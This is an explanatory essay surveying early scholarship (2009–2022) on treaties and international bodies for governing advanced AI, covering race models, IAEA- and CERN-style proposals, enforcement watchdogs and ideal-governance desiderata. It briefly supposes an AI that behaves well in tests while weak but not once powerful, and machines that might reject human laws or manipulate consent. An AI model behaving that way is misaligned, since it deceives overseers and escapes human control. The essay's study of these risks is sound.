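# Early scholarship on international institutions and treaties for advanced AI

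## Why scholars looked to existing international bodies for a model

From 2009 through 2022, a small number of researchers asked which treaties or international organisations could govern advanced AI (highly capable, general-purpose systems, including ones not yet built). Many of them started from arrangements that states had already accepted for other technologies. The usual models were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons; CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science; and the arms-control treaties of the Cold War.

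The period opens in 2009 with the first work on arms control for general AI and closes with the arrival of ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone in power was asking about such institutions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recount in *Global AI governance* that the UN Secretary-General, the British prime minister and the head of OpenAI were soon arguing for a new AI body modelled on organisations like the IPCC and the IAEA. Some papers from spring 2023 belong to the period before ChatGPT because they complete research that was already under way.

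### Why national rules seemed too little

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, described four routes to catastrophe. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make dictatorships very hard to remove. Sudden shifts in military power could tempt a great power into war. Developers could build superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values. Competition could gradually force everyone to give up what they care about to keep pace. Dafoe argued that all these risks are negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and that they cross borders. A country with strict rules for its own laboratories is still exposed to a careless laboratory abroad.

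A state that shows restraint also risks falling behind. Suppose two states are each a year away from a system with great military value, and testing it properly takes six months more. If only one state tests, the other gets the system first and gains the advantage. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests, although both would prefer that both test. Competition in which the gains from being ahead push rivals to cut safety is called a race dynamic.

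The severity of the trap depends on what the two sides believe. If each thinks that an untested system would still serve its builder, each gains by rushing, whatever the other does. If each thinks that an untested system could destroy its builder too, each has much less reason to rush and would wait if it could be sure that the other was waiting. Dafoe saw some hope in this second case, since a shared belief in grave danger is one of the conditions under which states cooperate. In both cases, though, each side needs to know what the other is doing, and a national law cannot provide that information.

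The same problem arises in a less dramatic form in ordinary regulation. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues pointed out in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states with looser rules may gain a competitive edge, which gives each state a motive to loosen its own. They added that AI developers are often multinational firms, which can work in several jurisdictions at once.

Large firms have an advantage in AI services because more customers give them more data, which improves their products and attracts still more customers, and because serving each additional customer costs little. Dafoe thought this could produce an international oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value, and he reported that countries without an AI industry already feared being shut out. A government acting alone would struggle to tax such firms if they could move elsewhere, so he asked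 whether states might negotiate and enforce a global tax system.

These arguments support different arrangements. An agreement to prevent a race mainly needs the few parties able to compete in it. Roberts and colleagues observe that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to contain the main risks. But if the concern is that a few countries will capture most of the benefits, an agreement among only those countries could make the problem worse. Early scholars seldom had to choose between these arrangements because most wrote about one problem at a time.

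The need for cooperation does not make it likely. Dafoe listed conditions that favour cooperation and judged that AI compares badly with other fields on most of them. It is hard to agree on what counts as compliance and hard to verify it, and parties are tempted to break an agreement and put themselves at risk if they alone keep it. He counted the relationship between China and the West as a favourable condition because it was relatively cooperative compared with earlier arms races. This point had weakened by 2024, when Roberts and colleagues described American export controls on chips, matching Chinese industrial policy, and talk of an arms race that had reduced trust on both sides.

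### The forms that an agreement can take

International rules differ in how binding they are and in whether anyone is employed to administer them. Norms, the least binding, are rough shared understandings of what conduct is unacceptable and what will follow from it. Soft law writes such understandings down in declarations, standards and guidelines that are not legally binding. One example is the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in November 2021. It also shows the weakness of soft law, since Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of those states went on to work with UNESCO on the tools for applying the recommendation, and that the rest suffered no consequences.

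A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It can spell out duties in detail, which makes it more effective if it is well drafted but also harder to agree on. An international organisation is a standing body that states set up to carry out a shared task. It has staff and can settle unclear cases, check compliance and host further negotiations. A few can also punish violations. Some scholars use the term more broadly. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review, also counts the small secretariats that service a treaty and informal groups of states such as the G7.

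According to Dafoe, cooperation often starts with norms, then moves to weak bilateral or regional treaties, and only then to institutions. Many proposals for AI go straight to institutions.

Arms control means agreed limits between states on developing, holding or using weapons. Zwetsloot (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a reading list for newcomers to the field, noted that some specialists reserve the term for cuts in weapons and capabilities, while others follow the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin and include any measure likely to produce mutual restraint. Under the broader definition, even buying arms can count as arms control if it makes the situation between the two sides more stable.

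Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Zwetsloot wrote that cooperation often fails to emerge when nobody can observe compliance, and that even when observation is possible, its burdens can prevent or erode cooperation. For AI, much of this discussion focuses on compute, the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Inspectors can find and count chips, but a finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

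### Four borrowed models

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and was founded in 1957. According to the IAEA's *History*, its statute gives it two jobs, to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. AI scholars liked this pairing because AI also has civilian and military uses that are difficult to separate. They also liked how the agency began. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the statute together during a tense phase of the Cold War, which suggests that rivals can build such a body before they trust each other. The same history records that developing nations feared a world of atomic "haves" and "have-nots". The agency did not start work at full strength, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung,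 a German political foundation, dates its first inspection to 1962.

CERN conducts research and has no regulatory role. Twelve European states founded it, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25, which fund its programmes and sit on the council that decides its policy. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out work for military requirements and commits the organisation to making its results generally available. Favre (2017), in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, gave its founding aims as restoring Europe's scientific standing and promoting peaceful collaboration between European states after the war. CERN appealed to scholars as a model for AI because countries could pool money and talent in a shared laboratory instead of racing each other. A duty to publish would be awkward, though, for an AI laboratory whose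 results might be dangerous.

The IPCC gives governments an agreed account of the evidence on climate change. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member states (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists assess published research and state how certain each finding is, but they do not tell governments what to do. A panel of this kind seemed the easiest of the four models to copy because states give up very little by joining. Proponents hoped that governments with a shared understanding of the risks would find it easier to agree on rules later.

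Under arms-control treaties, each rival accepts limits because the other does too. Dafoe cited the efforts that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a success worth studying. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against each other's missiles. Such treaties appealed to scholars because they directly addressed the race between the states least inclined to trust one another, and did not always need a new organisation to run them.

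The borrowed names also served as shorthand for how much power a body would hold. The mildest version of Dafoe's international agency would only write safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance; he thought this almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A stronger version, which he labelled the "WTO" or "IAEA" model, would also check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions on violators. A still stronger agency could enforce the rules itself. The strongest model was the Atomic Development Authority, which American planners proposed in 1946 to own dangerous nuclear materials, but which was never created. Dafoe also took his wording for the mildest agency from the IAEA's statute, so a call for an "IAEA for AI" could mean either a body that writes standards or one that carries out inspections.

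In a later article, Dafoe was cautious about whether these precedents carry over to AI. Clear successes in governing powerful technologies are rare in history, he wrote, and AI involves different nations, more private actors and broader stakes. A precedent can answer critics who say that states would never accept a certain kind of constraint, but it cannot show that states would accept it for AI.

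### Doing without a new organisation

Founding a new body was only one option, and Maas and Villalobos set three others beside it.

A large state or bloc can regulate at home and let the effects spread. The best-known example is the "Brussels effect", in which a company that must meet European rules to sell in Europe may find it simpler to build one product for every market. Export controls are a blunter tool that denies other countries the chips needed for advanced AI. A major advantage of acting unilaterally is that nobody else has to agree. But market rules have little effect on a military programme that sells nothing, and chip controls can make a treaty less likely. According to Roberts and colleagues, a Chinese delegate complained at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that American export controls were undermining cooperation.

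Many international lawyers preferred to apply existing law, much of which applies regardless of the technology involved. For example, the laws of war already require any attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so states do not need a new treaty to apply that rule to autonomous weapons. Lawyers had also applied existing law to submarines and cyberwar, with results that Maas and Villalobos judged mixed. The approach is strongest on how states use AI. It offers much less guidance on whether a company should train a more capable general system in peacetime, the question that most troubled researchers worried about catastrophe.

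The remaining option is to adapt existing organisations and treaties. Tallberg and colleagues give a small example from 2015, when states amended the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic to deal with automated vehicles. The UN's agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications could each handle AI in their own field, and one proposal would have given the G20 a coordinating committee for AI. This approach works well when a body is already responsible for the subject, but none was responsible for general-purpose AI.

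Roberts and colleagues nevertheless favoured adapting existing institutions. They described the current arrangements as a weak regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a central authority, and thought it more realistic to strengthen that complex than to found an ambitious new body amid rivalry between the great powers. Even Maas and Villalobos, who studied new institutions, conceded that states increasingly stretch old bodies and norms instead of creating new ones, and that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often fail to account for this. Supporters of a new body hoped it would suit the novelty and stakes of advanced AI better than a committee attached to an existing organisation.

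### Who was writing, and how few they were

One group studied existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its main centres were the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their researchers knew each other well. The Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the report of a workshop on coordination between great powers, lists participants from all three, along with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after nineteen years. Its farewell account described its topics as having once led a precarious existence at the margins of a single philosophy department.

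Another group, international lawyers, wrote mostly for law journals. A third worked at security think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security in Washington and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and published policy reports. The think tank researchers usually wrote about near-future military AI, especially autonomous weapons, while the existential-risk researchers were thinking of general systems that might be decades away.

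None of these groups was large. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible". His Oxford group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was probably the best-known team in the field, and GovAI (2018) reported a core of five full-time researchers. Its annual report describes ten pieces of work from that year, including a survey of AI experts and a study of China's AI strategy, but none is mainly about the design of an international agency. Dafoe's agenda devotes about one page of more than fifty to such agencies. Zwetsloot, introducing the readings on arms control and AI, wrote that "not much thinking has been done" on the subject yet. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues still described research on the global governance of AI as being in its infancy, although by the Council of Europe's count international organisations had launched 166 AI governance initiatives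 since 2015. Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions that year, many of them only months old.

The groups also read each other's work unevenly. Zwetsloot's list for arms control and AI has four items, on autonomous weapons and nuclear arms. It omits Carl Shulman's 2009 paper on arms control for general AI and Grant Wilson's 2013 proposal for a treaty on emerging technologies, although Shulman was close enough to the Oxford group that Dafoe thanked him by name in the agenda. These omissions are weak evidence by themselves, since a beginner's reading list need not be complete. But Tallberg and colleagues, who came from political science, named only two exceptions to the general lack of work on global AI governance, both from 2021, even though they cited some of the Oxford research elsewhere in the same article. The overlapping names of proposed bodies may reflect the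 same habit. In the review by Maas and Villalobos, IAIO stands for both a forum for discussion and standard-setting and a body that would certify whole countries, while IAIA stands for two different agencies and an agreement on military accidents.

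## The first treaty proposals for general AI, 2009 to 2019

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), the first paper on arms control for general AI, addressed the pessimistic argument that regulation would fail. Some writers expected that software as capable as a skilled human would arrive this century and design better successors, which would design better ones still, a runaway process they called an intelligence explosion. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down and allow time to make such machines safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries would compete for the research, and some of them pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

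### How AI differs from the bomb

Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison in a 2011 extended abstract. They concluded that states would have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

Part of the gain comes from how much a small lead could be worth. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States could have kept its early monopoly only with great expense and loss of life. If an intelligence explosion sped up research enough, a state only months ahead could have technology many generations more advanced, perhaps enough to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. This gives any state that might come second a strong reason to want a treaty, and any state that might come first a strong reason to cheat on it. The experts in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial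 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) were still debating whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance.

The danger also comes earlier. A nuclear weapon does most of its harm when it is used, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. An advanced AI could cause a catastrophe while its builders were still developing it, for instance if it behaved well in tests while it was weak but stopped doing so once it had more power. Everyone would share this risk, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. The nuclear record offers little evidence of how leaders would weigh the two. Manhattan Project scientists did ask whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations made this look extremely unlikely, so no government had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of extinction to get the bomb.

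Other differences make a treaty harder. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to watch scientists and computers throughout every participating country. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that has secretly built a bomb, but a country that has secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. A ban would also sacrifice large economic and medical benefits to prevent a distant and unfamiliar danger.

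Shulman and Armstrong thought AI itself might ease the problem. If early systems gave some powers a decisive lead without causing a disaster, those powers could use those systems to enforce safety rules on all later work. However, the powers that lost the race would not have agreed to this enforcement.

Much of this reasoning depends on the intelligence explosion being sudden. If progress speeds up gradually and rivals keep pace, a lead of a few months matters much less. States would then have less to fear from coming second, and sanctions would regain some of their power to deter.

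### Whether talking about a race would start one

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argued that governments would probably join the race to build general AI. He doubted that the American military would leave such a powerful technology in private hands, and expected it to take over a project from Google or Facebook at some point. He thought private developers might avoid this if progress was unexpectedly fast, or if they stayed hidden or moved to a country willing to protect them. Writing for charitable donors, he suggested that funding international cooperation in general might reduce the danger from AI, although he suspected that technical research on safe AI was more valuable.

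The history Tomasik collected was discouraging. Ted Greenwood, an arms control scholar, had concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop while the agreement lasted. A year later, Greenwood allowed that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles was arguably more significant, but it restricted one application of a known technology. Tomasik also pointed to successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. His best hope was some form of global unification, since a single world government would have no rivals to race.

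A friend warned Tomasik that governments might start racing sooner if they heard more about an AI arms race. Some evidence supported this worry. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of the risks. They thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Tomasik still favored discussing the issue openly. He argued that popular films had already spread the basic idea, and that governments could hardly work out how to verify limits on a technology they had never considered. If they started decades early, they could also try negotiating without falling far behind.

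### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how several teams competing to build the first powerful AI might skimp on safety. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

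Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while its rival has a capability of 1.2 and chooses 0.4. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. The less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

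The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but only nine in ten of its wins avoid disaster, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.49. Neither team has a reason to cut safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

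If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each in this example chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A weak team would seldom win anyway, so it gives up little by taking risks to win more often. The overall risk of disaster rises to one third.

When both capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends on the leader's margin. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and takes full precautions. Its rival can overtake it by cutting safety to just below 0.7, and at *e* = 1 the rival prefers an almost 70% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader then has to cut its own safety. This continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.3, when the rival could win only by giving up precautions altogether. The probability of disaster is then 70%. Across all possible margins, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

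The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster at µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes beating a rival more valuable. Extra teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting its precautions. When capabilities are public, having more teams also tends to narrow the gap in capability between the two strongest.

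These effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding competitors can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low.

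The model's results depend heavily on µ, and nobody knows its value for AI. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to zero, the teams are nearly equal, a tiny cut in precautions is enough to win, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. The model assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous a given level of safety is, and that each sets its level once. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a laboratory might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed that their current work could end humanity. The reader saw this as a reason to doubt that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress.

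The model does not test inspections, so its finding on information is not evidence against them. Its teams learn how capable their rivals are, but they have no agreement to check compliance with. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can hinder trust, and that teams able to coordinate could agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. They advised reducing enmity and encouraging groups to merge.

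### A treaty run by experts

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute outlined a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He considered only bioengineering an immediate threat, but he expected the three fields to overlap increasingly and wanted a treaty that could cover new technologies without new negotiations. He thought it had to be global because research can move to another country. For example, the physicist Richard Seed had threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

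A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil-society representatives would run the treaty. Wilson modeled it on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces detailed rules under broader laws. The body could require permits, set safety standards for laboratories or ban a technology outright. States could overturn its decisions by a vote of either a majority or two-thirds. A similar vote could amend the treaty, and the amendment would bind even the states that had opposed it.

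Wilson proposed restricting AI research when the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, rather than listing forbidden research. He took this test from the European Commission's guidance on precaution. States would then have to regulate the work or halt it, and its developers might have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Putting the burden on developers matters greatly for AI, because a regulator who first had to prove that an unprecedented technology was dangerous might never be able to act. Where research could not establish the probability of a disaster, Wilson suggested that states take any affordable step against the worst case, such as requiring a failsafe in every superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

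Under Wilson's proposal, laboratories whose research passed a certain level of danger would have to register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. Scientists would have to monitor their colleagues' conduct as well as their own. Laboratories that broke safety rules would be fined, and governments would be liable for serious damage that their poor oversight allowed. Wilson also wanted courts that could judge low-probability scientific risks, either special national "science courts" or an international court open to citizens.

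Most of these measures suit biology better than software. An inspector can visit a secure virus laboratory or put an electronic tag on a DNA synthesiser. Most of Wilson's examples of dangerous research also involve viruses. He left the experts to decide what kind of AI research would require registration, and did not say how much risk is acceptable for any of the three technologies. He also said little about why a leading AI power would join a treaty under which other states could outvote it.

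The treaty would also need a host organization, and Wilson considered the UN and the World Health Organization. In an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he and Seth Baum also considered the UN's environment programme, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, and they thought a new body was perhaps the best option. States have not filled the gap that Wilson identified. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argues that existing AI rules cover issues such as consumer safety and privacy but do not address the existential threat.

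### Building it together instead of banning it

In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), the Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel doubted that states would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The United States, China and Russia would want the economic advantages, and conventions that restrict research are difficult to monitor. On autonomous weapons specifically, they wrote that practically any engineer with a personal computer could work in secret for a state, even one that had signed a ban. They doubted that nuclear-style inspections would stop cheaters from gaining a decisive advantage.

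They preferred that all UN members develop superintelligence together, and cited the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project as precedents. Superintelligence would have the legal status of common heritage of mankind, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives to the deep seabed, so no state or company could appropriate it. An international authority would license public bodies and companies to work on it for peaceful purposes only.

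Castel and Castel did not explain how this authority would reach decisions or find unlicensed work. The second omission is serious because a secret unlicensed project is as hard to detect as one that breaches a ban. Companies may disclose their work if a licence benefits them enough, but licensing does little about a state that hopes to get ahead of the others. As a further protection, Castel and Castel wanted programmers to build universal human-rights norms into the machines, although they conceded that several competing machines might decide to reject all human laws.

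In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a treaty for the joint development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Every UN member would ratify this Benevolent AGI Treaty, and a special UN agency would oversee the building of the world's first and only AGI. Countries would share the costs equitably and treat the AGI as a public good that no one could monopolize. They suggested basing the treaty on the 23 principles from a 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar, California. Daniel Dewey had also suggested a single international project.

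Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cited the racing model in support, since teams that work together have less reason to cut corners. They thought its warning about information would apply only to nations seeking an advantage, but those are the nations a treaty has to constrain. A member could contribute to the joint project, learn from it and run a second project at home. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy were aware that AGI would be much easier to copy than earlier disruptive technologies, and called for research on how to prevent unauthorised copies.

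### An agency that can stop other projects

In case the world was not ready for that much cooperation, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also proposed a global watchdog. With jurisdiction in every country, it would track government and company projects and could freeze or terminate unlawful ones on its own authority. It would find them using member states' intelligence services and cybersecurity systems. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought hackers and other small groups would be harder but not impossible to monitor. They also mentioned using an AI system to monitor and delay AGI development, but warned that this would bring its own risks.

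They rated the watchdog less likely than the joint project, because it is easier to bring people together to build something than to create a group that tells everyone else what not to do. Their outline does not define when a research programme counts as AGI, so it is unclear what the watchdog could stop. It has no voting rule and no procedure for dealing with a nuclear power that refuses to halt its programme. The watchdog would also rely on national intelligence services, and a state could share what it knows about its rivals while withholding information about itself.

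The idea of an international body with powers of enforcement goes back to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, and Reinmar Nindler also proposed an enforcement agency for AI. Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green considered a UN-backed agency to control AI in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), a broad survey of options. They distinguished local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global solutions such as this agency, which prevent a dangerous system from appearing anywhere. They thought the agency would need much tighter and faster controls than existing agencies have, and would in effect be a world government for the single purpose of containing AI. They did not draft a treaty for it.

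Critics of global governance objected to concentrating power in this way. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, argued that proposals for global governance overstate the benefits of collaboration and understate its drawbacks. Lerner considered national governments more accountable, and thought a global sovereign more likely to threaten humanity's future than states with limited territory. This objection is strongest against an agency that can halt any project on its own authority, and weaker against Wilson's experts, whom states could overrule. But leaving the matter to national governments does not solve the cross-border problem that Dafoe described.

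Several of these authors had little faith in inspections because they thought skilled people could do AI research almost anywhere. The most capable systems turned out to need large numbers of specialised chips, which gave later treaty writers something to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications available. Inspectors would know what to look for under a limit on scale, which was not true of the Benevolent AGI Treaty. Research that needs few chips is still about as hard to find as Castel and Castel feared.

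## Research on ideal governance, 2016 to 2022

Most early treaty proposals were about how states could prevent a disaster. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also asked what good government would look like in a world with superintelligence. The first version of their paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, dates from 2016, and it came out as a book chapter in 2020. They assumed that superintelligence could arrive this century, and imagined cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research, and growth rates several orders of magnitude above today's. They listed "desiderata", the qualities that any good proposal for such a world should have, rather than drafting a treaty or charter.

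### Advice for people with different values

People disagree about what a good society is, so a list of this kind could easily have become a statement of its authors' politics. To deal with this disagreement, Bostrom and colleagues asked in which direction superintelligence should move a person's views on policy, wherever that person starts. They did not argue for a single moral theory or work out the implications of several.

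They called this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political or moral position, and the arrow shows how someone in that position should change their policy once superintelligence is on the way.

Suppose a person thinks that states should give economic equality an emphasis of *X* today. In the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, the person should give it an emphasis of *f*(*X*). In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount, so someone who cares a great deal about equality and someone who cares very little should both care somewhat more, and they would still disagree by as much as before. The function can be more complicated, because some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others became more important.

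The method is useful only if *f* follows some pattern. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that *f* would be just a lookup table if superintelligence had unrelated implications for every ideology. They also left out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want a general rule to attack more.

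### Efficiency, allocation, population and process

The desiderata under efficiency concern the total benefit available. Superintelligence might greatly improve health and living standards, and perhaps end biological ageing, so Bostrom and colleagues wanted it to arrive soon enough for people alive today to benefit. It might also kill everyone, so they wanted much more effort on safety. They also hoped to limit the chaos that rapid change could bring. Their most far-reaching item was "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic steps in time if a failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe. Their examples were intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with one supreme decision-maker that can stop any threat to its position.

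Allocation is about who gets wealth and power. Everyone alive would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, including, in their example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They thought fairness required giving her a share of the benefits too, since nobody could compensate her after a fatal disaster. They also wanted institutions to limit how much the transition concentrated wealth and power or redistributed them at random.

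The population heading covers digital minds. If some AI systems can suffer, developers could mistreat huge numbers of them without noticing. Copying causes a separate problem for democracy. If a digital mind with one vote could make a million copies that would all vote as it does, a democracy would have to deny votes to some beings that are otherwise just like people, restrict copying, or let power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues mentioned the option of making each voter share a single vote with any new beings they create.

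Process is about how people make decisions. Bostrom and colleagues wanted decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding, and rules that could adapt. For instance, consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but it would mean little if an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggested that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. They also wanted the world to be able to impose global arrangements much faster than states negotiate treaties, or else to slow AI development until ordinary decision-making could keep up.

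### How growth changes the case for sharing

The clearest example of the method is a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. It would have been unaffordable in 2018, however generous people were, because paying the 7.6 billion people then alive would have cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times world output of $81 trillion.

If the world economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, the same income would take only 5% of output. That would require a little over six doublings from the 2017 level. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace this would take more than two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that an economy run by human-level machines might double every year or even every month.

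Someone who believes the rich owe the poor a great deal would support the payment as soon as it became affordable. Someone who believes the rich owe only a little might refuse to give up half of all output but accept 5%. Both become more willing to share without changing their values. The usual worry that a basic income would discourage work also matters much less once machines do most of the work.

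A sufficiently rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, so going from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than going from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues called this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They saw two ways to secure it. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or a single dominant actor could happen to be slightly generous, which would leave everyone else dependent on that actor's character.

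They also argued from self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would lose more by ending up with nothing than they would gain from a second fortune, so an early agreement to share works like insurance. The argument weakens as it becomes clear who is ahead, which is a reason to make such promises early. Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, presented the Windfall Clause, a promise by companies to share extreme profits, as a way to turn these long-term goals into policy.

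However, growth addresses only objections about cost. Someone who considers all redistribution theft will reject a 5% tax as firmly as a 50% tax. A government that wants to be stronger than its rival gets no closer to that goal when both become richer. This is a serious limit for international agreements, because the states most likely to race are the ones that care most about their relative position.

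### From good outcomes to institutions

In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe named this work "AI ideal governance" and placed it beside the study of technology and politics. He compared the whole field to building a city. Some researchers study the materials, such as the price and strength of steel. Others study the conflicts between developers, residents and businesses. Those working on ideal governance draw up the master plan.

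He gave several reasons for drawing one. People can influence events better if they know what outcome they want, and rivals may cooperate more readily if someone can describe a future that both of them like. Powerful governments and firms may also accept limits today if they can see that the long-term plan respects their interests. The work has immediate uses too, because an international coalition of AI developers would need ways to show its members that it is well run and outsiders that it is not a threat. Finally, some rules are easier to adopt while the stakes are low.

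Dafoe turned general hopes for governance into questions that a constitution has to answer, about who should be entitled to make which decisions, under what conditions and by what voting rules, and who should receive what information. He did not answer them. He admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of his agenda and of the field, and he gave it about four pages, mostly of questions. He advised AI researchers to recruit political scientists, who had long studied the design of governments, instead of reinventing the subject.

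The desiderata also conflict, and Dafoe thought the central tension was between security and autonomy. Security means preventing AI from causing a catastrophe, which might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects by someone able to shut them down. Autonomy means freedom for individuals and sovereignty for states. Dafoe asked which stabilising arrangement would infringe on autonomy the least, and left open whether several cooperating powers could provide enough security without concentrating authority. He listed the protections countries already use against dictators and oppressive majorities (elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism), but did not work out how a global AI agency would apply them.

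### When states might agree

A well-designed institution is of little use if states will not join it. Dafoe offered six conjectures about the conditions for cooperation and compared AI with other fields on each.

| Cooperation is more likely when | How AI compared in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see racing as a threat to everyone's existence |
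| The parties otherwise trust each other | Favourable, because China and the West got on relatively well for rivals in an arms race |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| Anyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
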